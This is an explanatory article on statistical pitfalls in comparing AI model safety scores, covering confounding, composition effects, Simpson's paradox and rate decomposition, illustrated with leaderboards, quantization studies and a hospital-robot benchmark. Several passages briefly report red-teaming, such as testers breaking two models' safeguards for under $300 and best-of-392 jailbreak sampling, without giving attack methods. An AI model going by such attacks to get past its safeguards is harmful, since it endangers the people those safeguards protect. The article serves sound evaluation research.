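# Confounding and composition effects in comparisons of AI model safety

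## What does a comparison of model safety claim?

Companies, governments and independent laboratories test the safety of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by sending them many requests and counting the unsafe responses. They publish the counts as percentages, often in a ranked table called a leaderboard. Readers use these tables to conclude that one model is a safer purchase than another, that one company takes more care than its competitors, that newer or larger models are safer, or that open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download and run) are more dangerous than closed ones.

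These conclusions need different evidence, even when they are based on the same percentages. A gap between two companies' averages may come from better safety work, the size and age of the models, the way the tester ran them, or the choice of models included in each average. Researchers in medicine and education have long had to distinguish between such explanations, and most of the concepts below come from those fields.

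### How a tester makes a safety score

To measure a model's safety, testers send it a set of prompts. Some sets contain plain harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. The violation rate is the share of these requests for which a judge finds that the model's response breaks a stated rule. Other sets contain adversarial prompts, which people or programs have worded to get past a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that lead to a response judged harmful. A lower value is better for both rates.

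The tester has to define "the model" by more than its name. Hidden instructions that precede the user's text, randomness in word choice, a cap on response length and filters outside the model can all change the responses. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of 72 papers on language models and security, points out that one name, such as ChatGPT, can cover several versions, sizes and levels of compression.

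Next, the judge (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) marks each response as safe or unsafe. Judges make mistakes, and they may make more of them on some models than on others. Finally the tester takes an average. If there are $n$ prompts, and the judge $J$ gives 1 to an unsafe response $R_i$ and 0 to a safe one, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i).$$

Many leaderboards combine several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at a standard, tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including violence and deception. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public benchmarks with one of the company's own, and it gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. A model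 that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero, but it would rank much lower on this index than on violation rate alone.

### One table, three questions

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. It sorts models by developer and labels their weights as open or closed. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 5.7%. A business could use these figures to decide which model to deploy, and a journalist could use them to write that OpenAI has better safety practices than Google. A researcher could add the older and smaller models and ask whether scale or time makes models safer.

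People easily slip from one of these uses to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models under identical conditions. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of the other two held. Each model comes from a different developer, so a ranking of models looks just like a ranking of companies. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker of individual models under a headline about a whole class, with open models "faring worst".

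The remedy starts with defining the estimand, the exact quantity an analyst wants to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow the idea from international guidelines for clinical trials. They ask evaluators to settle four things before choosing a method: the population of cases, how to handle the data, the metric and how to aggregate it. An invented example with two providers, Alder and Birch, shows why this matters. Each provider has released four models, and all eight were given the same test.

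| Provider | Large models (2026) | Small models (2024) | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | three models, 10% each | one model, 30% | 15% |
| Birch | one model, 10% | three models, 30% each | 25% |

For a business choosing a model, the estimand is the difference in violation rate between two models, configured as the business would use them, on the requests its users will send. If the candidates are Alder's large model and Birch's small one, the business should compare 10% with 30%, without adjusting for size. The gap may be due entirely to size, but the business gets the size along with the model. The test conditions need to resemble the business's own. The business should also ignore the averages in the last column. If it can only run a small model, they would lead it to conclude that Alder is safer, when the two providers' small models have the same rate.

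The question about safety practice has a different estimand. It is the average change in violation rate if the same models, with the same sizes and release dates, had gone through Alder's safety work instead of Birch's:

$$E\left[Y(\text{Alder's practice}) - Y(\text{Birch's practice})\right],$$

where $Y$ is a model's violation rate and $E$ an average over a common mix of sizes and dates. In the example this is zero as far as anyone can tell, since models of the same size and year score the same. The ten points between the averages are a composition effect, a difference that comes from what went into each average and not from any difference between like items. With two large and two small models each, both providers would average 20%. (With other numbers, pooling can even reverse the order.)

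For the question about scale, the estimand is $E[Y(\text{large}) - Y(\text{small})]$, the change in violation rate if the same provider had built a larger model at the same date with the same safety practice. Nobody can assign a release date to a model the way a doctor assigns a drug, but people can change the methods that arrived with that date. "Newer models are safer" can therefore be a description of a trend or a claim that newer methods caused the improvement. In *AI safety gaps*, Fried and Mills (2026) report a test by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in mental distress. Leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. Describing this trend requires no adjustment for model size, but crediting it to newer safety training requires ruling out the other things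 that changed between versions.

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, distinguish description, which summarises the data, from prediction, which maps known features to unknown ones, and causal inference, which concerns how the world would look if something had been different. Only causal inference requires causal knowledge in addition to data. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) formulates the tasks as separate mathematical problems and adds that high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect. A formula that predicts violation rates perfectly from model size would still not show whether making a model larger lowers its rate.

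### A precedent from schools

Education researchers met the same ambiguity when British authorities published examination results school by school. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, distinguish two kinds of school effect. The Type A effect compares a child's results at a given school with the results expected at a typical school, whether the difference comes from teaching, classmates or neighbourhood. Parents choosing a school care about this effect. The Type B effect compares the school with one in an identical context whose practice is of average effectiveness. Officials need this comparison to judge the staff.

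A business choosing a model is in the parents' position, and someone who grades providers on their safety work is in the official's. The business has an advantage over the parents because a tester can send identical prompts to every model. Schools take in different children, so a fair Type A estimate has to adjust for their background. Identical prompts are equivalent to having identical pupils in every school, an experiment that Raudenbush and Willms could only imagine. The advantage disappears when scores come from ordinary use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that the user-side factors behind the choice of a model can also affect how its output is judged, so raw averages from usage logs compare different populations of users.

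Type B effects are much harder to estimate, because researchers seldom measure practice and schools in different contexts probably differ in practice as well. The same problem arises with AI providers. As Evertz and colleagues note, many providers no longer disclose details of their training data, and outsiders often have to infer safety practice from the scores it is supposed to explain.

Unlike a school, which does not choose its neighbourhood, a provider chooses, within its budget, how large a model to release. Someone might therefore consider releasing a small model with weak refusals poor safety practice in itself, and refuse to adjust for size. That position is defensible, but it has a different estimand, which anyone making the comparison this way should state.

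### A diagram of causes

Whether to adjust for a factor depends on what causes it and what it causes. Researchers show these relationships in a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A reasonable diagram for safety scores has seven variables: provider, size, release date, capability, safety training, test conditions and score.

The provider decides a model's size, release date and safety training, so it has an arrow to each. Release date has an arrow to size because computing power gets cheaper, and arrows to capability and safety training because methods improve. Size has an arrow to capability. Capability, safety training and test conditions each have an arrow to the score. Provider and release date also have arrows to test conditions, because companies offer different settings and filters and a tester may have written the prompts with particular models in mind.

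Some of these arrows have better support than others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats size as an upstream cause of capability. It cites two analyses in which one dominant factor behind benchmark results correlates strongly with size, but its own statistical model does not allow causal conclusions. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger support for holding a model's origins fixed. It examines 4,576 models from a public leaderboard, many of which different people had adapted from the same few base models. Models descended from five of the eight most common base models showed roughly the same pattern of variation across benchmarks, while descendants of the other three departed from it. The paper therefore treats the base model as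 a common cause of every capability. Its benchmarks measure capability, so it supports the arrows into capability but provides no evidence about the arrows from capability to a safety score.

A model's provider can affect the conditions under which the model is tested, as happened when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. In one test, OpenAI (2025) replayed conversations that human testers had developed against particular OpenAI models. Anthropic's models did very well, but the prompts targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI warned that such results were not a strict like-for-like comparison.

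A confounder is a factor that affects both which group a model belongs to and its score. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in describing the result as a confusion of seeing with doing. If the groups are Alder's and Birch's large and small models, release date is a confounder because the later models are larger and also had newer safety training. The 20-point difference between large and small models could come from size or from the newer training. For the question about safety practice, size is itself a confounder when richer providers both train larger models and do different safety work.

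A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. For example, a larger model may refuse more harmful requests because it is more capable and so recognises disguised ones. Capability is then a mediator between size and safety score, and an analyst who compares only equally capable models removes part of the effect under study. Hernán and colleagues give a well-known medical example. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight and raises infant mortality, yet among low-birthweight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers. An automatic procedure that adjusted for birthweight could therefore make smoking look beneficial.

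A collider is a common effect of two factors, and selecting on it creates a new relation between them. Suppose a leaderboard lists only models with many customers, and a model wins customers either by being large and capable or by having a strong safety record. Small models with weak safety training never get onto the list, so the small models that are listed will have unusually good safety training. A comparison of the listed models by size will then understate the effect of size on safety.

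Adjustment also needs overlap, meaning that the groups contain models of similar size and date. Alder and Birch overlap on size, so an analyst can compare large models with large and small with small. But the large and small models do not overlap on date, because every large model in the table is from 2026 and every small one is from 2024. Regression software may still divide the 20 points between size and date, but only by assuming something about large models from 2024 and small models from 2026, and the table contains neither.

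### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can support a conclusion about which system is safer. They start with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The difference between these rates describes the patients in the trial. Concluding that the treatment improves survival for patients in general requires an inference from estimates to estimands. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, and someone could reasonably object that side effects and cost matter too.

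Suppose the researchers instead compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old. More people survive two years than three on almost any treatment, so a higher rate for the new treatment would not show that it is better, however many patients take part. The comparison lacks what the paper calls conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues find a similar problem in a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the 89% figure, a prompt was counted as a success if the best of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the 31% figure was based on a single response per prompt. If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

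The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each score must measure the quantity it stands for. The prompts have to represent the harmful requests at issue, and the judge has to apply the intended standard. The paper examines the ten prompts on political activities in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues. For one of the ten, a compliant response would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven others are borderline, and two are clearly harmless. Answering the harmless ones helpfully gives a model a worse safety score.

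The paper's cases concern single systems and attack methods, but coherence matters at least as much for averages over a provider's models. Alder's 15% and Birch's 25% accurately describe the two catalogues. But comparing them as evidence about safety practice is like comparing the two-year and three-year survival rates, because Alder's figure mostly reflects large, recent models and Birch's mostly reflects small, old ones.

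A comparison can be coherent without treating every model identically. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, says that scoring criteria and judges should always be comparable. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the evaluator's goal, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. The guidance deals mainly with capability tests.

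### Why narrow error bars do not help

Published scores often carry error bars, usually 95% confidence intervals. These are calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the quantity that the test estimates. They account for random variation in prompts and responses, but the analyst still has to choose the estimand, which is the quantity to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals are wider for the population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population.

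An observed gap between two scores is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{gap of interest} + \text{bias} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Bias here includes all error that comes from comparing unlike quantities. Using more prompts shrinks the sampling error, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but does not reduce the bias. In the Alder and Birch example, suppose there is no true difference in safety practice, the composition effect is ten points, and every response is an independent draw. With 25 prompts per model, an observed gap of ten points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 21, which includes the true value of zero. With 10,000 prompts per model, the interval runs from about 9.5 to 10.5, which excludes zero. The larger test is much stronger evidence that the catalogues differ, but it also gives readers much more misplaced confidence that the safety practices differ.

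Binette and Reiter describe an extreme version using language-model benchmarks in which both the models and the questions are fixed. The probability of ranking two models wrongly is then either 0 or 1. If the mix of questions favours the worse model, that model will come first every time the whole test is run.

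## How can pooling reverse a comparison?

Pooling Alder's and Birch's models made the two providers look different although their models were equally safe at each size. Pooling can also reverse a comparison. A provider can have safer models than its competitor at both small and large sizes and still have the worse average. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a relation that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data.

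*Simpson's Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a medical treatment. Treated men do better than untreated men, and treated women do better than untreated women, but when all patients are pooled, the treatment makes no difference. A doctor who learned the patient's sex would prescribe the treatment, whichever sex it was, but would see no reason to without that information, even though every patient in the example is a man or a woman. According to the encyclopedia, Karl Pearson (1899) and George Yule (1903) were the first to point out such cases, and the name comes from Edward Simpson, whose short 1951 paper discussed how to interpret them.

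The mathematician Colin Blyth, who gave the paradox its name in 1972, stated it in conditional probabilities. For two providers A and B, with $U$ standing for an unsafe response and $s$ for a subgroup such as small models, a reversal means that

$$P(U\mid A) > P(U\mid B)\quad\text{although}\quad P(U\mid A,s)\le P(U\mid B,s)\ \text{for every } s.$$

### Two providers with ten models each

Suppose A and B have each released ten models, and a tester has run the same test on all of them.

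| Provider | Small models | Large models | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight models, 40% each | two models, 10% each | 34% |
| B | two models, 50% each | eight models, 15% each | 22% |

A's models are safer at both sizes, by ten points among the small ones and five among the large ones. Yet A's average is twelve points worse. The arithmetic is simple once each average is written as a weighted sum. If $w_{P,s}$ is the share of provider $P$'s models in size group $s$, and $r_{P,s}$ is the violation rate of that group, the pooled rate is

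$$R_P=\sum_s w_{P,s}\,r_{P,s}.$$

For the two providers this gives

$$R_A = 0.8\times 40 + 0.2\times 10 = 34, \qquad R_B = 0.2\times 50 + 0.8\times 15 = 22.$$

Most of A's weight falls on small models, which have high violation rates whoever makes them, and most of B's falls on large ones.

A reversal requires the providers to have different mixes of model sizes, because with the same mix, A's lead at each size would carry over to the average. Size must also matter a lot compared with the difference between providers. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest rates in it, so A can fall behind B only if A's worst group has a higher rate than B's best group. Here A's worst rate is 40% and B's best is 15%. If A's small models had a rate of 14%, no mix of sizes could put A behind B.

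### Taking the mix out of the comparison

Standardisation replaces each provider's own weights with a common set. With equal shares of small and large models, A's rate is $0.5\times 40+0.5\times 10=25\%$ and B's is $0.5\times 50+0.5\times 15=32.5\%$, so A leads by 7.5 points.

Equal shares are only one choice of weights. If both providers had A's mix, the rates would be 34% and 43%, a lead of nine points for A. With B's mix they would be 16% and 22%, a lead of six. A leads under any shared mix because it is ahead at both sizes. If A were ahead on small models and behind on large ones, the choice of weights could determine which provider led, and the analyst would have to justify that choice by the question being asked. For example, someone worried about harm to the public might weight each size by how much people use it.

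Demographers have the same problem with death rates. A country can have higher death rates than its neighbour at every age and a lower death rate overall, because its population is younger. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a gap into a part that comes from the rates and a part that comes from the mix. Kitagawa's decomposition, in its usual two-part form, is

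$$R_A-R_B=\sum_s \frac{w_{A,s}+w_{B,s}}{2}\,(r_{A,s}-r_{B,s})+\sum_s \frac{r_{A,s}+r_{B,s}}{2}\,(w_{A,s}-w_{B,s}).$$

The first sum is the rate part. It takes the difference between the providers at each size and weights it by their average share of models of that size:

$$\frac{0.8+0.2}{2}(40-50)+\frac{0.2+0.8}{2}(10-15)=-5-2.5=-7.5.$$

The second sum is the composition part, which takes the difference in shares and multiplies it by the average violation rate at each size:

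$$\frac{40+50}{2}(0.8-0.2)+\frac{10+15}{2}(0.2-0.8)=27-7.5=+19.5.$$

The 12-point gap between 34% and 22% combines two effects. A's models are 7.5 points better when compared at the same mix of sizes, which narrows the gap, but A's larger share of small models widens it by 19.5 points. If the comparison is meant to measure safety practice, and size is the only other difference, those 19.5 points are bias that more prompts would not remove.

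The averages in the formula are a convention. An analyst could weight the rate differences by B's shares alone and get −6 and +18, or by A's shares alone and get −9 and +21. Kitagawa's version gives values halfway between these results.

Size could be the best predictor of a model's violation rate and still contribute nothing to the composition part of the gap between two providers, if both had the same mix of sizes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives a similar example, in which race may help a great deal to explain who is poor in a regression, while a change in racial composition between two years explains little of the change in the poverty rate.

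### The Berkeley admissions

The best-known real case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed 12,763 applications. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Equal rates would have produced 277 more admissions of women. Since departments made most of the decisions, the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four showed a significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six showed a significant bias against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

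The pooled figures left out where people applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be harder to get into. The researchers calculated how many women each department would be expected to admit, and found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected overall. They noted that federal agencies could have used the pooled figures to justify withholding research money.

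Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, give the counts for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

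Just over half of these men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) standardise both groups to the combined pool of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Kitagawa's formula splits the 14.2-point gap into a rate part of 3.6 points in the women's favour and a composition part of 17.8 points against them.

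Zhou and colleagues split the same gap differently, using a method from game theory to attribute part of it to the number of applicants in each department and part to the number of admissions. The applicant part is +14.5 points and the admissions part is −28.7. Neither is a composition effect in Kitagawa's sense, because changing the number of applicants changes a department's admission rate as well as its share of the total. Both splits add up to the full gap, so readers need to know what the parts of a decomposition measure.

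### Which figure answers the question?

The finer breakdown is not always more trustworthy, although it was in the Berkeley example. The two-provider table shows why if its numbers describe a different situation.

Suppose first that A and B are providers, as before, and that each provider's budget fixed the sizes of its models before the safety team began work. An official wants to know whose safety practice works better. Size is a confounder here, so the official should compare models of the same size, or standardise. A does better on either comparison.

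Now suppose A and B are two methods of safety training. Researchers take twenty similar models and randomly assign ten to each method. Method A often damages a model's general ability, leaving eight models weak and two capable, while method B leaves two weak and eight capable. Weak models more often fail to recognise a harmful request, and the violation rates are the same as in the table, with "weak" in place of "small" and "capable" in place of "large". A developer choosing a method should now use the pooled rates, 34% for A and 22% for B, and choose B. Ability is a mediator here, so comparing only models of equal ability would leave out the harm that method A does by making models weaker. It would also compare the two models still capable after method A with the eight still capable after method B, and those two may have been unusually robust to begin with.

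The developer's mistake would be to overlook that choosing method A makes a weak model more likely. This would be easy to do, because method A is better whether the model turns out weak or capable, and so seems better overall. The statistician Leonard Savage had formalized this reasoning as the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would prefer one option if an event occurred, and also if it did not, should prefer it without knowing which will happen. Blyth gave an example to show that the principle does not apply to choices that involve a sequence of operations.

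Pearl, in *Simpson's Paradox*, explains the reversal in causal terms, including why it strikes people as paradoxical. An action that lowers the violation rate in every subgroup must lower it overall, provided that the action leaves the sizes of the subgroups alone. In symbols, the rate that would follow from choosing A is

$$\sum_s P(s\mid \text{choose A})\; r_{A,s},$$

where $r_{A,s}$ is now the rate that A would cause in subgroup $s$. If choosing A and choosing B lead to the same probabilities for each $s$, no reversal is possible. People rely on this intuition about actions when they read a table of observed rates, in which the shares can differ for any number of reasons.

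Bandyopadhyay, Raghavan and colleagues disagree with part of this in *Truths about Simpson's Paradox*. They distinguish why the reversal seems paradoxical, which conditions produce it, and what to do when it occurs, and they argue that causes matter only to the last question. They have a point about the conditions, since the arithmetic for A and B needed only weights and rates. But people use safety rankings to choose a model or judge a provider, so they have to decide which figure to act on.

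In the Berkeley case, both the pooled and the by-department figures are meaningful. An applicant's sex can influence which department they apply to, and that choice affects their chance of admission, so department is a mediator. Bickel and colleagues still had good reason to split by department, because they were asking whether admissions committees treated men and women differently, which excludes the effect of where people applied. They also had to assume that men and women applying to the same field were equally qualified. The pooled gap still reflected a disadvantage for women, which the researchers traced to earlier schooling and socialisation that steered women towards crowded and less well-funded fields.

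A provider's choice of model size can play either role, as the previous section's disagreement over small models with weak refusals suggests. Splitting by size may also not be enough. If all of A's small models are recent and all of B's are old, the ten-point lead among small models could be due to the models' ages.

### Weakened, hidden and reversed relations

People often use "Simpson's paradox" for any case where a pooled figure disagrees with its parts. These disagreements are of several kinds, and some need a different remedy. Three kinds appear in the two-provider example if A's catalogue changes while B's catalogue and all the violation rates stay the same.

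| Small models among A's ten | A's average | B's average | What pooling does to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 22% | leaves a six-point lead, since the mixes match |
| 3 | 19% | 22% | weakens it to less than the lead at either size |
| 4 | 22% | 22% | hides it |
| 8 | 34% | 22% | reverses it |

Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) strictly define the reversal in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*. The pooled data must point one way and no subgroup may point the same way, though ties are allowed on one side. The comparison of A and B with eight small models meets this definition. Berkeley's six largest departments do not, because men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E. At Berkeley, the average over departments reverses instead. Alder and Birch are an example of what Yang and colleagues call Yule's association paradox, in which a difference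 appears in the pooled data but in none of the subgroups.

The same paper warns against counting one reversal several times. If every large model is recent and every small model is old, splitting by size and splitting by date produce identical subgroups, so a reversal found both ways should be counted once. In the real datasets Yang and colleagues examined, 20% to 48% of the reversals were duplicates of this and similar kinds.

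Opposite changes can also cancel out. Bickel and colleagues imagined one department that admitted 50 too few women and another that admitted 50 too many. Their adjusted total would then have been zero, hiding two strong biases. Standardisation cannot fix this, because cancellation occurs even when the mix is constant. Mixing very different models in one table can also hide a relation between two scores, and may do so for violations and refusals of harmless requests.

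### Two studies of language models

Two studies from 2026 invoke Simpson's paradox for language models. Both document something that pooling conceals, but neither shows a strict reversal.

Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Developers often check that a compressed model still writes well and take this as a sign that it is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 versions of six small open-weight models, covering several levels and methods of compression. It paired measures of quality, such as the similarity of responses to reference answers, with measures of safety, such as the share of harmful requests refused.

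A correlation pooled over all 51 versions reflects both whether models that write better also refuse more and whether compression that harms a model's writing also harms its refusals. Only the second relation matters to a developer compressing a particular model, so Kadadekar also calculated the correlations separately for each model. All 36 pairings were positive for some models and negative for others. The similarity measure, for example, rose with refusals in three models and fell with them in the other three.

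Kadadekar calls this a direct instance of Simpson's paradox, but it doesn't meet the strict definition, because at least one model's correlation has the same sign as the pooled correlation, whichever sign that is. The paper also shows the pooled correlations only as shades of colour in a chart, without values to compare with the separate ones. The mixed signs are weaker evidence than they look, because each correlation rests on only eight or nine versions of a model. If quality and refusals were unrelated in all six models, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and a pairing would show both signs with probability $1-2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 97%. The result counts against a strong relation shared by all the models, but it does not establish that the relation runs in opposite directions in different models. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations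 have limited power.

Comparing each model with its own uncompressed or least compressed version is much more convincing, because the mix of models cannot affect the result. In nine cases, quality fell by no more than two points or rose, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten. One compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8 points on the similarity measure, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, two compression methods damaged both quality and safety, so a developer who worked only with that model might well have trusted the shortcut. All nine cases held when a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 responses. The largest of the six models has about seven billion parameters, so the study provides no direct evidence about much larger ones.

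Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied what happens to other biases when developers train a model to be less biased about gender. They tested three models before and after this training on multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance. Half the questions are ambiguous because the text does not say which of two people fits a description, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include enough information to tell. When both kinds of question were pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model.

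The split by kind of question changes the picture. These are the results of Llama 3.1 8B on physical appearance:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 57.6% | 43.3% | −14.3 |
| Settled by the text | 68.0% | 88.2% | +20.3 |
| Pooled | 62.8% | 65.7% | +3.0 |

After the training, the model picked out a person more often when the text gave no grounds for it. Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance also fell by 11 points in Mistral 7B and by 2.4 in Qwen 2.5 7B. (The Qwen figures deserve less trust, since the same table lists a p-value of 1.611, and a probability cannot exceed 1.)

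Cancellation explains the findings of Paraschou and colleagues, although they link them to Simpson's paradox. The pooled gain is in the same direction as the change on one kind of question and in the opposite direction to the change on the other. The mix of questions was almost half and half before and after training, so Kitagawa's composition part is close to zero. Mistral's mix shifted slightly because training made the model give more answers in the required format, but this accounts for only about a third of a point.

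The mix of questions still matters, because the benchmark's designers chose it. If a share $a$ of the questions were ambiguous, Llama's pooled change would be $-14.3a+20.3(1-a)$. This is negative when $a$ exceeds about 59%, so the same training would then have appeared to make the model worse.

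## Are larger and newer models safer?

The reversal between A and B depended on small models having much higher violation rates than large ones. Studies of real models have had mixed results on this. Some found that larger and newer models are safer, some found no effect of size, and a few found that a new release was less safe than the one before it. Much of the disagreement comes from other differences, such as who made the models and how the testers ran them.

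### Seventy-two models and a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is one of the most thorough attempts to separate the effects of model size from those of release date. The study had 72 language models control a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received a description of the room, its patients and its equipment, and a list of 11 skills, such as picking up an object or switching a machine on or off. It then received one harmful instruction, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and could either refuse or return a plan for the robot.

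There were 270 such instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked every response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses in which the judge found at least one breach. It averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% for the safest model to 98.1% for the least safe. The median was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models, which people can use only through a company's service, and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models.

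| Family | Versions tested | Base models released | Sizes public? | Mean violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 to 4.6 | 2025–2026 | no | 13.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 2.5 to 3.1 | 2025–2026 | no | 28.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 3.5 Turbo to 5.4 | 2024–2026 | no | 36.9% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2024–2026 | yes | 63.4% |
| Gemma (Google) | 3 and 4 | 2025–2026 | yes | 64.4% |
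| Llama (Meta) | 3 to 3.2 | 2024 | yes | 80.7% |

Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61 across all 72 models, −0.40 among the proprietary models and −0.46 among the open-weight ones. A correlation of −1 would mean that each model had a lower violation rate than every older model, and 0 would mean there was no trend. Larger models also tended to have lower violation rates, though less consistently, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between size and violation rate across the 46 open-weight models.

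### What went into each family's average

Readers could use the table to rank six families, but its averages cover very different collections of models, including seven Claude, seven Gemini, 12 GPT and 17 Llama models.

One of the 12 GPT models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a version from January 2024 that broke the rules in 93.3% of cases. Without it, the GPT average would be

$$\frac{12\times 36.9-93.3}{11}\approx 31.8\%.$$

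A single old model therefore adds five points to the GPT family's average and accounts for more than half of its 8.9-point gap to Gemini. It also makes OpenAI's models look far less consistent than they are, since the standard deviation of the GPT rates falls from 21.1 points to about 12 without it. Anthropic and Google had also released models by January 2024, but the study tested none of those models.

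The Llama average has a different problem because most of the models in it probably aren't Meta's own. The study included 14 models that developers had made by further training existing open-weight models on medical material. Nakao and Takemoto report no separate medical family, and the only models outside the six families in the table are Phi and DeepSeek, so each medical model must count towards the family of the model it started from. At least three started from Gemma or Qwen, so up to 11 of the 17 Llama models were retrained by other organisations. The other six would be Meta's own, which matches the number of text models with up to 70 billion parameters that Meta released in those series.

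Across the 14 pairs, the retrained medical model's violation rate averaged only 3.4 points lower than its general-purpose counterpart's, and it was lower in just seven pairs. All 17 Llama models exceeded 60%, so Meta's own models must average more than 60%, but the 80.7% figure does not measure Meta's safety practice.

Claude and Llama are 67 points apart, and here the comparison lacks the overlap that adjustment needs. Meta released the newest of the tested Llama base models in September 2024, and Anthropic released the oldest of the tested Claude models in May 2025. Nobody can tell from these data whether a Claude model from 2024 would have done as badly as Llama did, or whether a Llama model from 2026 would do as well as Claude. (Meta's Llama 4 came out in April 2025, but the study did not include it.)

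### A regression on size and date

Nakao and Takemoto tried to separate the explanations with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates general effects together with variation between groups. For model $i$ in family $j$, the violation rate $y_{ij}$ is

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{size}_{ij}+\beta_2\,\text{date}_{ij}+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and both size and date are in standard deviations from their averages. The term $u_j$ is the amount by which a whole family lies above or below the level predicted from its models' sizes and dates, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining difference for an individual model. The data were 45 open-weight models from four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. DeepSeek was excluded because it had only one model.

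The intercept $\beta_0$ was 0.692, so the regression predicts a violation rate of 69.2% for a model of average size and date. The coefficient was −0.105 for size and −0.130 for date. The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but the violation rate stays in its original units, so a model one standard deviation larger has a predicted rate 10.5 percentage points lower, and a model one standard deviation newer has a predicted rate 13 points lower. The predictions for individual models are typically off by about 15 points, the square root of the residual variance of 0.022.

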